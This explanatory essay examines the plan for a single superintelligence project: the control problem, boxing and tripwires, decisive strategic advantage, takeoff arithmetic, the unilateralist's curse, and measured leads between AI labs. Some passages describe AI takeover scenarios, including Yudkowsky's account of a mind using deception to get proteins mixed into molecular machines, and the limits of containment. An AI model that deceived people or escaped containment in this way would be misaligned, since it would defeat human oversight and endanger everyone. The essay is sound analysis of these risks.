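# Proliferation pressure and the plan for a single superintelligence project

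## What is the single-project plan, and which ideas does it rest on?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive field. Whoever builds one has to keep it under control and deal with others who are trying to build their own. Proliferation pressure is the tendency for more and more actors to become able to build superintelligence as methods become public and computers get cheaper. The single-project plan responds to that pressure by having one project build superintelligence first, after which its rivals merge with it, agree to stop, or lose the chance to build their own. The name covers several proposals, the best known of which come from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

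One laboratory might have a superintelligence it can control, meaning that the staff can reliably direct the system or that it reliably shares their aims. A less careful rival might be a year behind, skipping tests that the leader ran, with engineers who do not know whether their system will obey them. If both carry on, in a year the world will contain an uncontrolled superintelligence as well as a controlled one, and the leader's safety work on its own system will have no effect on the rival's. The essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) describes a harsher version, with hardly any lead. A careful Dr. Good works out the principles of AI and holds off from building a superintelligence until he has done the safety work, but he puts his results on the internet, where a careless Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches on a superintelligence.

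The leader in the first case has a year, which it could use in several ways. It could invite the rival to join, offering a share of the benefits and a say in decisions if the rival closes its own programme. Bostrom's common-good principle, under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, is meant to make joining more attractive than racing. The leader could also persuade the rival to stop while remaining independent, perhaps with inspections to check that it has. Or it could stop the rival without its consent, by getting a government to shut the laboratory down or by using the superintelligence itself, though this would take a great deal of power. In the reasoning associated with Yudkowsky, a "pivotal act" is a single large action that prevents others from building a world-destroying AI.

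### The control problem

Bostrom calls the difficulty of keeping a superintelligence safe the control problem. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher describes it as the problem engineers have in ensuring that the AI they create acts in a way consistent with human flourishing. Bostrom divides the possible methods into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do.

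Boxing is a form of capability control in which the developers cut the system off from the outside world as far as they can, for instance by running it on isolated computers and letting it communicate only through a text screen. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book in 2014, wrote in *Superintelligence 13* that this is difficult because the system has to interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate.

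Domesticity is a form of motivation selection in which developers give the system modest goals, such as answering questions accurately while changing as little else as possible, so that it has less reason to seize resources or resist its overseers. *Motivation selection method*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, lists domesticity with three other methods: writing the goals out directly, having the system work out for itself which values it ought to have, and starting from a mind with decent motives and making it more intelligent. Developers have to put their chosen method in place early. Bostrom's reason, according to Danaher's post on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) site, is that a finished superintelligence could have such an advantage over people that nobody could constrain it.

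All of this concerns one system in the hands of one project. Bostrom introduces the control problem through two agency problems. A sponsor wants the developers to carry out its wishes, and the developers want the AI to carry out theirs. Neither problem involves a competitor who builds a different AI. Incentive methods, a branch of capability control, come closest to an exception. They place the AI in an environment where it benefits from cooperating, and that environment may include other agents who would punish it for misbehaving. But those agents are there to control the developer's own system, and the method does nothing about a system built by somebody else.

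Grace concluded in a note to *Superintelligence 13* that boxing, stunting (limiting an AI's abilities or the information it receives) and tripwires (hidden tests that trigger a shutdown) seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that some unconstrained AI will overtake the controlled one "as soon as someone else isn't so careful". She added that this might be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could at least help people reach a more stable situation. The single-project plan describes one such situation.

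### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Whether the leader could stop others by its own strength depends on how far ahead it is. Chapter 5 of Bostrom's book introduces the term "decisive strategic advantage", which *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this level depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Whether a superintelligence confers the advantage therefore depends as much on what everybody else has as on the superintelligence itself.

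Bostrom measures the abilities an AI would need for a takeover in the same relative way. *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's summary of his sixth chapter, lists six of these "superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation and technology research. An AI has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. For the two laboratories, the rest of civilisation includes a rival that is a year from superintelligence and presumably already has a very capable system.

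The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence brings power so reliably. As Davis reads him, Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be to people what people are to mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were instead like an elephant to a mouse, since an elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but doesn't control what the mouse does.

A holder of a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody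 could thwart, or a moral code that everyone follows because doing so is in their interest, provided that the code coordinates behaviour tightly enough. It may contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and chapter 5 of the 2014 book, as Grace summarises it, defines a singleton by that ability.

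The single-project plan requires less than a singleton. A project that could find and shut down every rival attempt at superintelligence, but had no say over taxes or borders, would satisfy the plan without being a singleton in the sense of the 2005 paper. Keeping the project's power that narrow would be difficult, however, because some of the rivals may be states, and a body that no state can resist already has most of what a singleton needs.

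A project with a decisive advantage may also choose not to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power between 1945 and 1949, and it did not set up a world government by force. Chapter 5 gives several reasons why groups of people hold back in such a position. They dislike risking what they already have, and they know that revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. Conquest takes lives and resources, and conspirators fear that a smaller clique among them will push the others out. Bostrom thinks such considerations would restrain a superintelligent agent less. In the single-project plan, though, people control the superintelligence, so these restraints still matter unless the project hands the decision to the machine. Bostrom expects the losses involved in conquest to become a weaker restraint even on people, because a large enough technological lead would let them disarm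 others with little bloodshed.

### Fast and slow takeoff

The value of a one-year lead depends on the speed of the takeoff, Bostrom's word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Miles Brundage (2015) reports that Bostrom does not rule out a slow takeoff but thinks people should take the possibility of a fast or moderate one quite seriously.

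The reasoning starts from a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the optimisation power *O* that goes into improving it, meaning the effort and skill, divided by its recalcitrance *R*, meaning how hard it is to improve:

dI/dt = O / R

At first people do most of the improving. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system does most of the work on itself, so that *O* rises as *I* rises. If *O* is proportional to *I* and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. Now put two laboratories on the same curve, with a lead time *L* between them, lead time being how long the leading project stays ahead before a rival reaches the same capability. If the doubling time is *d*, the leader's capability exceeds the rival's by a factor of

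2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every twelve months, a leader with a twelve-month lead is twice as capable as its rival. With the same lead, the leader is 16 times as capable if capability doubles every three months, and 4,096 times as capable if it doubles every month. Nobody can measure intelligence on such a scale, so the figures only illustrate how sharply the gap depends on the speed of progress. If the doublings speed up, the gap widens further. This is why, in Grace's summary of the argument, a rival can begin its own takeoff before the leader has finished and still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

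Grace's post includes a dissenting view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. On the formula above, a one-year lead produces a gap that large only if capability doubles about every 27 days. Christiano considered such a productivity increase conceivable but unlikely. In his view, new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling or leasing an invention than by keeping it, and larger groups then overtake the small one.

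A commenter objected that the project would not have to outproduce the whole world, since exceeding the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start taking theirs. But he allowed that if AI research capacity suddenly became most of what matters, a company could go from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%.

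Brundage collected further doubts. The economist Robin Hanson regards intelligence as a name for being good at many separate mental tasks. On that view, there is no single place to improve it, and Hanson could not see how one project would improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Grace looked for evidence that spending more on a technology speeds it up and found surprisingly little, which counts against the role Bostrom gives to optimisation power. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that AI research might one day hit a kind of wall because of exponentially growing complexity. All of them were writing in 2014 or 2015 about systems that nobody had yet built. Brundage judged that Bostrom's book made an intelligence explosion worth serious study but did not settle whether one would happen.

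A project could still gain a decisive lead in a slower takeoff. Much also depends on how quickly ideas spread and how easily a project that is far enough ahead can stay there. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post, which *Decisive strategic advantage* lists as further reading, that even a "soft" takeoff can lead to such an advantage. But if progress is gradual and rivals learn quickly from the leader, the leader probably won't be able to stop them on its own. It would need their consent or a government's help.

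### The forecast and the recommendation

The forecast that one project will come to dominate is separate from the recommendation that one should, and a person can accept either without the other. Bostrom kept them separate in the 2005 paper. His singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and he thought it more likely true than not. He pointed to the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and to the possibility that an agency with a decisive lead in AI would use that lead to prevent others from catching up.

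He was much less definite about whether a singleton would be good. It could prevent arms races and solve other problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, but he also saw a risk that it would turn out bad. When one state among many goes wrong, its competitors can overtake it, its people can leave, and its reformers can copy more successful societies. None of these protections would exist under a bad singleton.

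Yudkowsky's early writing has the same two parts. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) quotes his "default scenario", in which the first self-modifying AI with greater-than-human intelligence has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He then asked to what extent a friendly AI would choose to use that power, and why, which are questions the forecast leaves open.

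Other writers move more quickly from prediction to recommendation. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. The recommendation in its title follows only if somebody will use that advantage to dominate, and if victory for the democracies is better than any arrangement that keeps everybody from dominating. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on a forecasting scenario, compares superintelligence with the early nuclear monopoly and argues that whoever gets it first will have a strong incentive to use it, possibly to bring about a bloodless change of regime elsewhere. This incentive helps predict what the leader would do, but it doesn't establish whether the leader would be justified.

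Bostrom wanted a singleton partly to protect against a leader of this sort. He worried that a state, an elite group or an individual might gain a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and use it to harm the rest of humanity or take enormous resources for itself. He observed that the winner might well form a singleton, but that one created beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly.

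## Why would one controlled superintelligence not be enough?

The argument that one controlled system is not enough has four premises:

1. The ability to build superintelligence spreads to more and more actors.
2. Some of those actors will be careless or malicious.
3. One uncontrolled superintelligence can cause irreversible harm.
4. A controlled superintelligence does not by itself stop other people from building an uncontrolled one.

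If all four premises are true, a project that solves the control problem for its own machine has only postponed the danger, because somebody else will probably build an uncontrolled superintelligence eventually unless something prevents it. The premises don't imply that a single project is the only way to prevent this. A treaty or a strong enough defence would do as well, if either worked.

### Testing the premises

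Dangerous technologies do not always spread quickly. Seth Herd, a researcher on AI alignment (the work of giving AI systems the aims people intend), noted in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, about eighty years after the first bomb. Governments can limit that number partly because bomb fuel is hard to make, and the difficulty of making advanced computer chips might help them limit the spread of AI. A commenter suggested a treaty to control chip factories, with processors that stop working unless an international body regularly renews their certificates. Herd doubted that such locks would hold against a state's engineers. He also thought the world probably already has enough computing power for AGI and needs only better algorithms. A reply to him estimated that efficiency had improved perhaps tenfold since 2017 and argued that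 making chips would remain the main obstacle. If that is right, the ability to build superintelligence could take decades to spread, though governments would have to keep working to limit it.

The spread would matter less if every builder were careful. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky expected most AI researchers to want safe systems, and to copy one another's successes once somebody had found a method that works. A leading project could help by publishing its method. But a hurried competitor may leave out the parts that take time, and a malicious one may use the method to make a dangerous machine obey. Two or three builders might all be careful and well-meaning, but it is hard to believe that fifty would be.

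It is harder to judge whether one uncontrolled superintelligence could do irreversible harm, because nobody has built one. Yudkowsky's chapter describes how a very fast mind might gain power over the physical world in about a week. It would design proteins, order them from commercial laboratories, and use payment or deception to get someone to mix them. The mixture would form a crude molecular machine, which the mind would use to build better ones. Yudkowsky admitted that he had simply imagined this scenario. He argued more broadly that such a mind would look for any way to act at its own speed, and would try another if people blocked the first. Davis's and Christiano's doubts about Bostrom's book apply here too, and a new superintelligence might meet strong resistance in a world full of systems almost as capable.

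The claim that a controlled system does not by itself stop others is almost true by definition. The system's owners could use it to find rivals, strengthen defences or bargain for an agreement, but someone has to decide on each step and carry it out.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

A small risk becomes a large one when enough projects take it. Suppose that project *i* has a probability p_i of producing an uncontrolled superintelligence, and that the projects' risks are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* projects does so is

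P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If ten projects each have an independent 5% risk of failure, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the chance of at least one failure is about 40%. To bring that down to 5%, each project would have to cut its own risk to about 0.5%.

Careful projects can do little to offset a careless one. Suppose nine projects each run a 1% risk of failure and a tenth runs a 30% risk. The chance of at least one failure is about 36%. Making the nine careful projects perfectly safe would lower it only to 30%, while stopping the careless one would lower it to about 9%. A leading project would therefore reduce the danger far more by stopping the careless rival than by perfecting its own system.

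Time has a similar effect. If *h* is a constant yearly hazard, meaning the rate at which failures occur, the chance of at least one failure within *T* years is

P = 1 − e^(−hT)

At 5% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 63% after 20 years and 92% after 50. Yudkowsky compared humanity to a person who never ages. If people a hundred years old had the death rate of 15-year-olds, they would still eventually die of accidents, and anyone who wanted to live a million years would have to cut their yearly risk almost to zero.

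The yearly risk need not stay constant, however, and the result is sensitive to how it changes:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one failure within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 5% a year throughout | 63% |
| 5% at first, doubling every ten years as more actors become able to build | 89% |
| 5% at first, halving every five years as builders learn | 29% |
| 5% a year, but defences contain nine failures in ten | 10% (counting only those that nobody contains) |

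If the hazard halves every five years, the total risk never exceeds about 30%. Repeated risk therefore makes failure nearly certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. Learning of this kind depends on failures that people survive, such as accidents with weaker systems. If the first serious failure is irreversible, nobody can learn from it. Defences also have to keep improving, because later systems may get past a defence that contained nine in ten of the earlier ones.

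The 40% figure for ten projects also changes if they share methods, because they will then tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safety method all ten use has a hidden flaw. If it does, each project has a 50% chance of failing, and if it doesn't, none of them fails. Each project still has a 5% risk, and the chance of at least one failure drops to about 10%. But the chance that five or more fail rises to about 6%, compared with less than one in 10,000 when the risks are independent. Shared methods therefore weaken the hope that controlled systems will outnumber the uncontrolled ones and restrain them.

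All of these inputs are invented, since nobody has measured the risk that a project will lose control of a superintelligence. Competition may also raise the risks by giving each project a reason to skimp on safety.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous choice can become more likely as the number of builders grows, even if they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. All of them want the common good, but each relies on an independent estimate of the action's value, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The most optimistic member then decides for the whole group. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other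 people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the paper's model, the action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* agents sees *V* plus a random error. If *V* is negative, each agent has some probability *p* of mistaking it for positive and acting. The chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is also the formula for independent projects that each carry the same risk.

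Suppose several laboratories are deciding whether to switch on a new superintelligence. Doing so would be a mistake, with a value of −1, but each laboratory estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory launches wrongly if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With four laboratories, the chance that at least one launches is about 50%, and with ten it is about 82%, even though no laboratory has become more careless or selfish.

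Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which agents in such a position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can share their evidence, defer to the group, or require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad initiatives are equally common beforehand, each of four agents should act only on an estimate above 1, whereas a single agent could act on any estimate above 0. In the laboratory example, this higher threshold reduces the chance of a wrong launch from about 50% to about 9%.

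*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* extends the same model to agents who also learn from what others do. If three well-informed laboratories have held back, the fourth has a reason to doubt its own optimism. Bostrom and colleagues would count this as one way of following their principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more basically that the historical record does not support the principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. People who acted against the general view have often done good. This is a serious objection to conformity in ordinary life, but it has less force for superintelligence if a single wrong launch could be irreversible. The curse also applies to a project considering stopping its rivals by force. If several groups could do so, the one most convinced that it is justified will act first.

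The same mechanism can block a good plan when everyone has to agree to it. If every signatory must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, for example, one mistaken refusal is enough to block it.

### Unanimous, majority and local strategies

In 2008 Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects, and he considered such strategies unworkable. A majority strategy needs most of a large group, such as a legislature or the countries in the United Nations, to cooperate. He thought this sometimes works if supporters have decades to build a movement. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to carry out a specific task, and he thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard but vastly easier than changing world politics.

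Which of these strategies can succeed depends on what the AIs can do. Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if its aims are good for people and stay that way as it improves itself. A majority strategy is enough if the first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Laws could then require researchers to report their safety methods, and a few mistakes would be tolerable. The task is easier still if one Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones.

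He thought a harder situation more likely, in which the first AI past some threshold settles the outcome. An unfriendly AI can then wipe out humanity, while a Friendly one can prevent a hostile AI from appearing or from harming people. The first AI's lead might be very small. In one of his examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before its competitor, gets nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses those hours to disable the competitor's research. Under this "first-mover effect", somebody has to build a Friendly AI at only one place and time, but it has to work on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

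Yudkowsky thought the situation would be hopeless if a single AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly ones, and no AI could stop people from building more. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. In this case the yearly hazard never falls, so the chance of failure approaches certainty over time. He thought this balance of abilities unlikely.

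Yudkowsky chose to prepare for the first-mover case, partly because he expected sharp jumps in intelligence and partly because he thought the preparation would be useful anyway, since an AI designed to stay Friendly in extreme conditions should also do so in milder ones. This argument is reasonable for engineering but weaker for politics. A project that expects to decide everything by being first has reasons to work in secret and distrust its rivals, and both would make it harder to assemble a majority if progress turned out to be slow.

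He also said that giving up a dangerous technology tends to require unanimity. This holds if any defector can go ahead undisturbed. But if most governments can detect a forbidden project and shut it down, they can enforce a ban without the defector's consent. Whether they can do this depends largely on how large and visible a project has to be. Inspectors are more likely to find a giant data centre than a program running in a basement.

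### The dilemma for capability control

A project that relies on the first-mover effect needs an AI that can restrain other AIs, and capability control may take that ability away. Yudkowsky raised this problem for AIs that choose not to increase their abilities past a fixed point. If these capped AIs can neither defeat uncapped ones nor prevent people from building them, they "cancel out of the equation", and AI development continues until someone builds a superintelligence, friendly or not.

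Boxing leads to the same choice. A boxed superintelligence that only checks mathematical proofs may be fairly safe, but it doesn't stop a rival laboratory from continuing its work. The developers could instead let it search the internet for rival projects and break into their computers. That might stop the rivals, but it would remove most of the confinement, and the developers' safety would depend on having given the system the right motives.

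Some options lie between these extremes, because people can act on what a confined system produces. It might, for example, find safer ways to build AI or help inspectors interpret signs of a hidden project. But such help takes effect only as fast as laboratories and governments act on it, which may be too slow if a rival is a year behind. The people who use it also have to check it. If they follow plans they cannot understand, the system has a large influence on the world even while confined.

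### Obedient systems in many hands

Developers could escape this dilemma by building a powerful system that reliably does what they tell it, but Herd argued in a 2024 essay that this might still end in disaster. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because obedience seems easier to build than good values and because the people who run AI projects like power. If progress is fairly slow, stopping every rival will be risky or bloody, and the leader may not try. More and more people will then own obedient AGIs that can improve themselves. Eventually one owner will tell an AGI to hide, build automated factories underground or even far from Earth, and keep improving until it has a weapon that will work. Each AGI in this scenario is controlled, in the sense that it does what its owner wants, but a single owner can still use one to cause a disaster.

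Herd called this a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a single round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting whatever the others do, which fits owners who want the world to themselves. An owner who would rather live in peace has a reason to strike only if it fears another will strike first. Game theorists call that situation a stag hunt. The players can stay at peace if each can see that the others are not preparing an attack, but they could not see this if factories were hidden.

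The risk of an attack rises steeply with the number of owners. If each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering an attack, and their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one attack over fifty years is 36% with nine owners. With a thousand owners, the chance is 63% in the first year. After discussing the essay with readers, Herd added that people could probably survive with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, though not indefinitely.

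One commenter thought the argument contradicted itself, because if the first to attack wins, the leader could also win by acting first, and a pivotal act would not be so difficult. Herd replied that a pivotal act can succeed and still be very bloody, so decent people would put it off. His main worry was that the worst person with an AGI would be the first to use it this way.

Another commenter thought defenders would keep pace, because both sides can grow production rapidly and an attacker starts with far fewer resources than everybody else combined. Herd answered that ruthless owners would start growing production earlier, since other people would hesitate to turn the moon into a weapons factory. He also thought physics favours attack, because releasing a lot of energy is easier than withstanding it, but he accepted that nobody knows the real balance. This disagreement matters more than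 any other in the exchange, because many owners can coexist if defence is strong enough, but even a few hostile ones are too many if attack is much stronger. A third commenter knew of no literature on the question and found that astonishing.

Several replies suggested that the AIs themselves could provide safety. Some argued that every owner would have superhuman advice, so if cooperation were clearly better for most owners, their AIs would tell them so. Herd agreed that owners would get this advice but was not sure that a better cooperative option exists. Advice also does little to restrain an owner who wants to dominate or destroy. Others hoped to build AIs with a conscience that would refuse harmful orders. A commenter pointed out that people can easily remove such values from models that anyone can download and modify. Refusals would then protect the public only where owners chose to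 keep those values, or where companies kept control of the models and sold access to them.

After the discussion, Herd thought the first groups with AGI would probably try to stop the others, even at considerable risk. He hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI development, share the benefits widely and use as little force as possible to enforce the ban. One commenter replied that an AI able to enforce such a ban might also be able to keep one country or company in power permanently. He would much prefer a world of many AGIs if defence could be made to work.

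## How soon do rivals catch up with a leading project?

A project that hopes to merge with its rivals, persuade them or stop them has to do it before they catch up. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers can only measure the leads between today's models, which are short. American companies are weeks or months apart, and Chinese developers have been about seven months behind them on average. The one-year lead in the earlier example of two laboratories would be long by this standard.

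### Measured leads

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) announced a study of how long each model had led the index, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest since GPT-4, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Because Epoch counted models, some of these changes may be a company's newer model overtaking its older one, and a company can stay in the lead longer than any one of its models.

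In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei sees unreleased models that outsiders don't, but his estimates are rough upper limits. He also has an interest in the subject as a competitor and a supporter of export controls.

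His estimate for China fits the public data. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Open-weight models, whose parameters (or weights) anyone can download and run, have been closer. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The scores are uncertain enough that Kimi K2.6's range slightly overlaps that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later and scored 159.4.

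The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the same lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI found through most of 2025. But two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in April, and AISI said its results did not predict whether open models would repeat them.

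Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that the gap then widened. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on offensive hacking, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and Anthropic's best scored 65, and suggested that the lag might reach nine months. The nine-month figure is a projection, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing.

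More developers are now near the frontier. Just after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. The Korea Times article names four Chinese companies whose models have challenged American ones.

Public release dates can hide part of a lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models back, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Holding a model back also uses up some of the lead. Anthropic withheld Mythos from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In November he announced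 that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which would be half of a three-month lead.

### Cheaper training and the largest spenders

Rivals would eventually reach the leader's present level even if nothing leaked, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to get there. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, a factor of about 1.7 a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14, or a factor of about 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year.

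These differences matter a great deal over several years. If costs fall threefold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1.4 million in six years ($1 billion / 3^6).

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of the $1 billion run after six years | Years until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | $41 million | 8.7 |
| 3-fold | $1.4 million | 4.2 |
| 4-fold | $240,000 | 3.3 |
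| 5.3-fold | $45,000 | 2.8 |

These figures leave out the cost of staff and failed experiments. They are also the cost of matching an old model, and the leader will have a better one by the time a rival does so.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given capability, and the "performance effect" is that everyone gets more from the same budget. If efficiency triples, a laboratory with $1 billion and one with $10 million can both do three times as much as before, but the first still has a hundredfold advantage. The largest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

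The same reasoning gives a rough formula for lead time. If the leader has *k* times its rival's computing power, and the effective computing power of both grows by a factor *g* each year through better algorithms and bigger budgets, the rival is behind by

L = ln k / ln g years

The top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cited in the ChinaTalk essay. IFP calculated from past trends that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. Under the formula above, that lead implies that effective computing power grows about 13-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so a sixteenfold advantage would give a lead of 14 to 29 months.

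The measured lead of about seven months is much shorter. Data from 2025 and 2026 therefore support only part of what Pilz and colleagues found. Every model to reach the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, which fits their argument. But rankings within the leading group do not closely follow spending. xAI's Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5, although Epoch speculatively estimates that it used over seven times as much training computation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5 less than six months after it, with about an eleventh of the estimated computation. If efficiency triples each year, that alone would explain a factor of about 1.7 over that time. The estimates could be far off, but Moonshot may also have benefited from work that other companies paid for.

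### Learning from the leader

The ChinaTalk essay compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. A follower knows which methods have worked and can skip many of the failures. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its weights and an account of how it was trained. Followers also save money by waiting, since companies that sell specialised training data to the leaders often sell it more cheaply to others months later.

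Publishing weights gives a rival the finished model, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, can work even when the weights are secret. In DeepSeek's own experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by trial and error solved 47% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while a model of the same size trained on answers written by R1 solved about 73%. A rival can do something similar by opening many accounts with a leading company and collecting its model's answers. According to the ChinaTalk essay, in February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million such exchanges by Chinese companies, and in September it attributed 151 million to Alibaba alone.

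IFP estimated that distillation erases about six and a half months of the 13-month lead that America's computing advantage should provide, though it had little direct evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Several Chinese companies deny this. They have also made their own efficiency advances, but the ChinaTalk essay doubts that these explain the small gap, because laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and also learn from Chinese laboratories.

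American companies now try to limit distillation by hiding their models' detailed reasoning and looking for accounts that harvest it. Anthropic says these measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Programming is harder to protect, because a customer has to see the code and commands that a model writes. A rival can check that code with automatic tests and train on whatever passes. Programming is also the skill that AI research needs most, so distillation may help a follower speed up its own research.

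A rival could erase a project's lead overnight by stealing its model weights. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. A thief with a copy of a frontier model would still need enough chips to run it and enough skill to build its successor. Amodei said Anthropic's delay was partly to protect the next model's weights better.

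### How fear of one project created others

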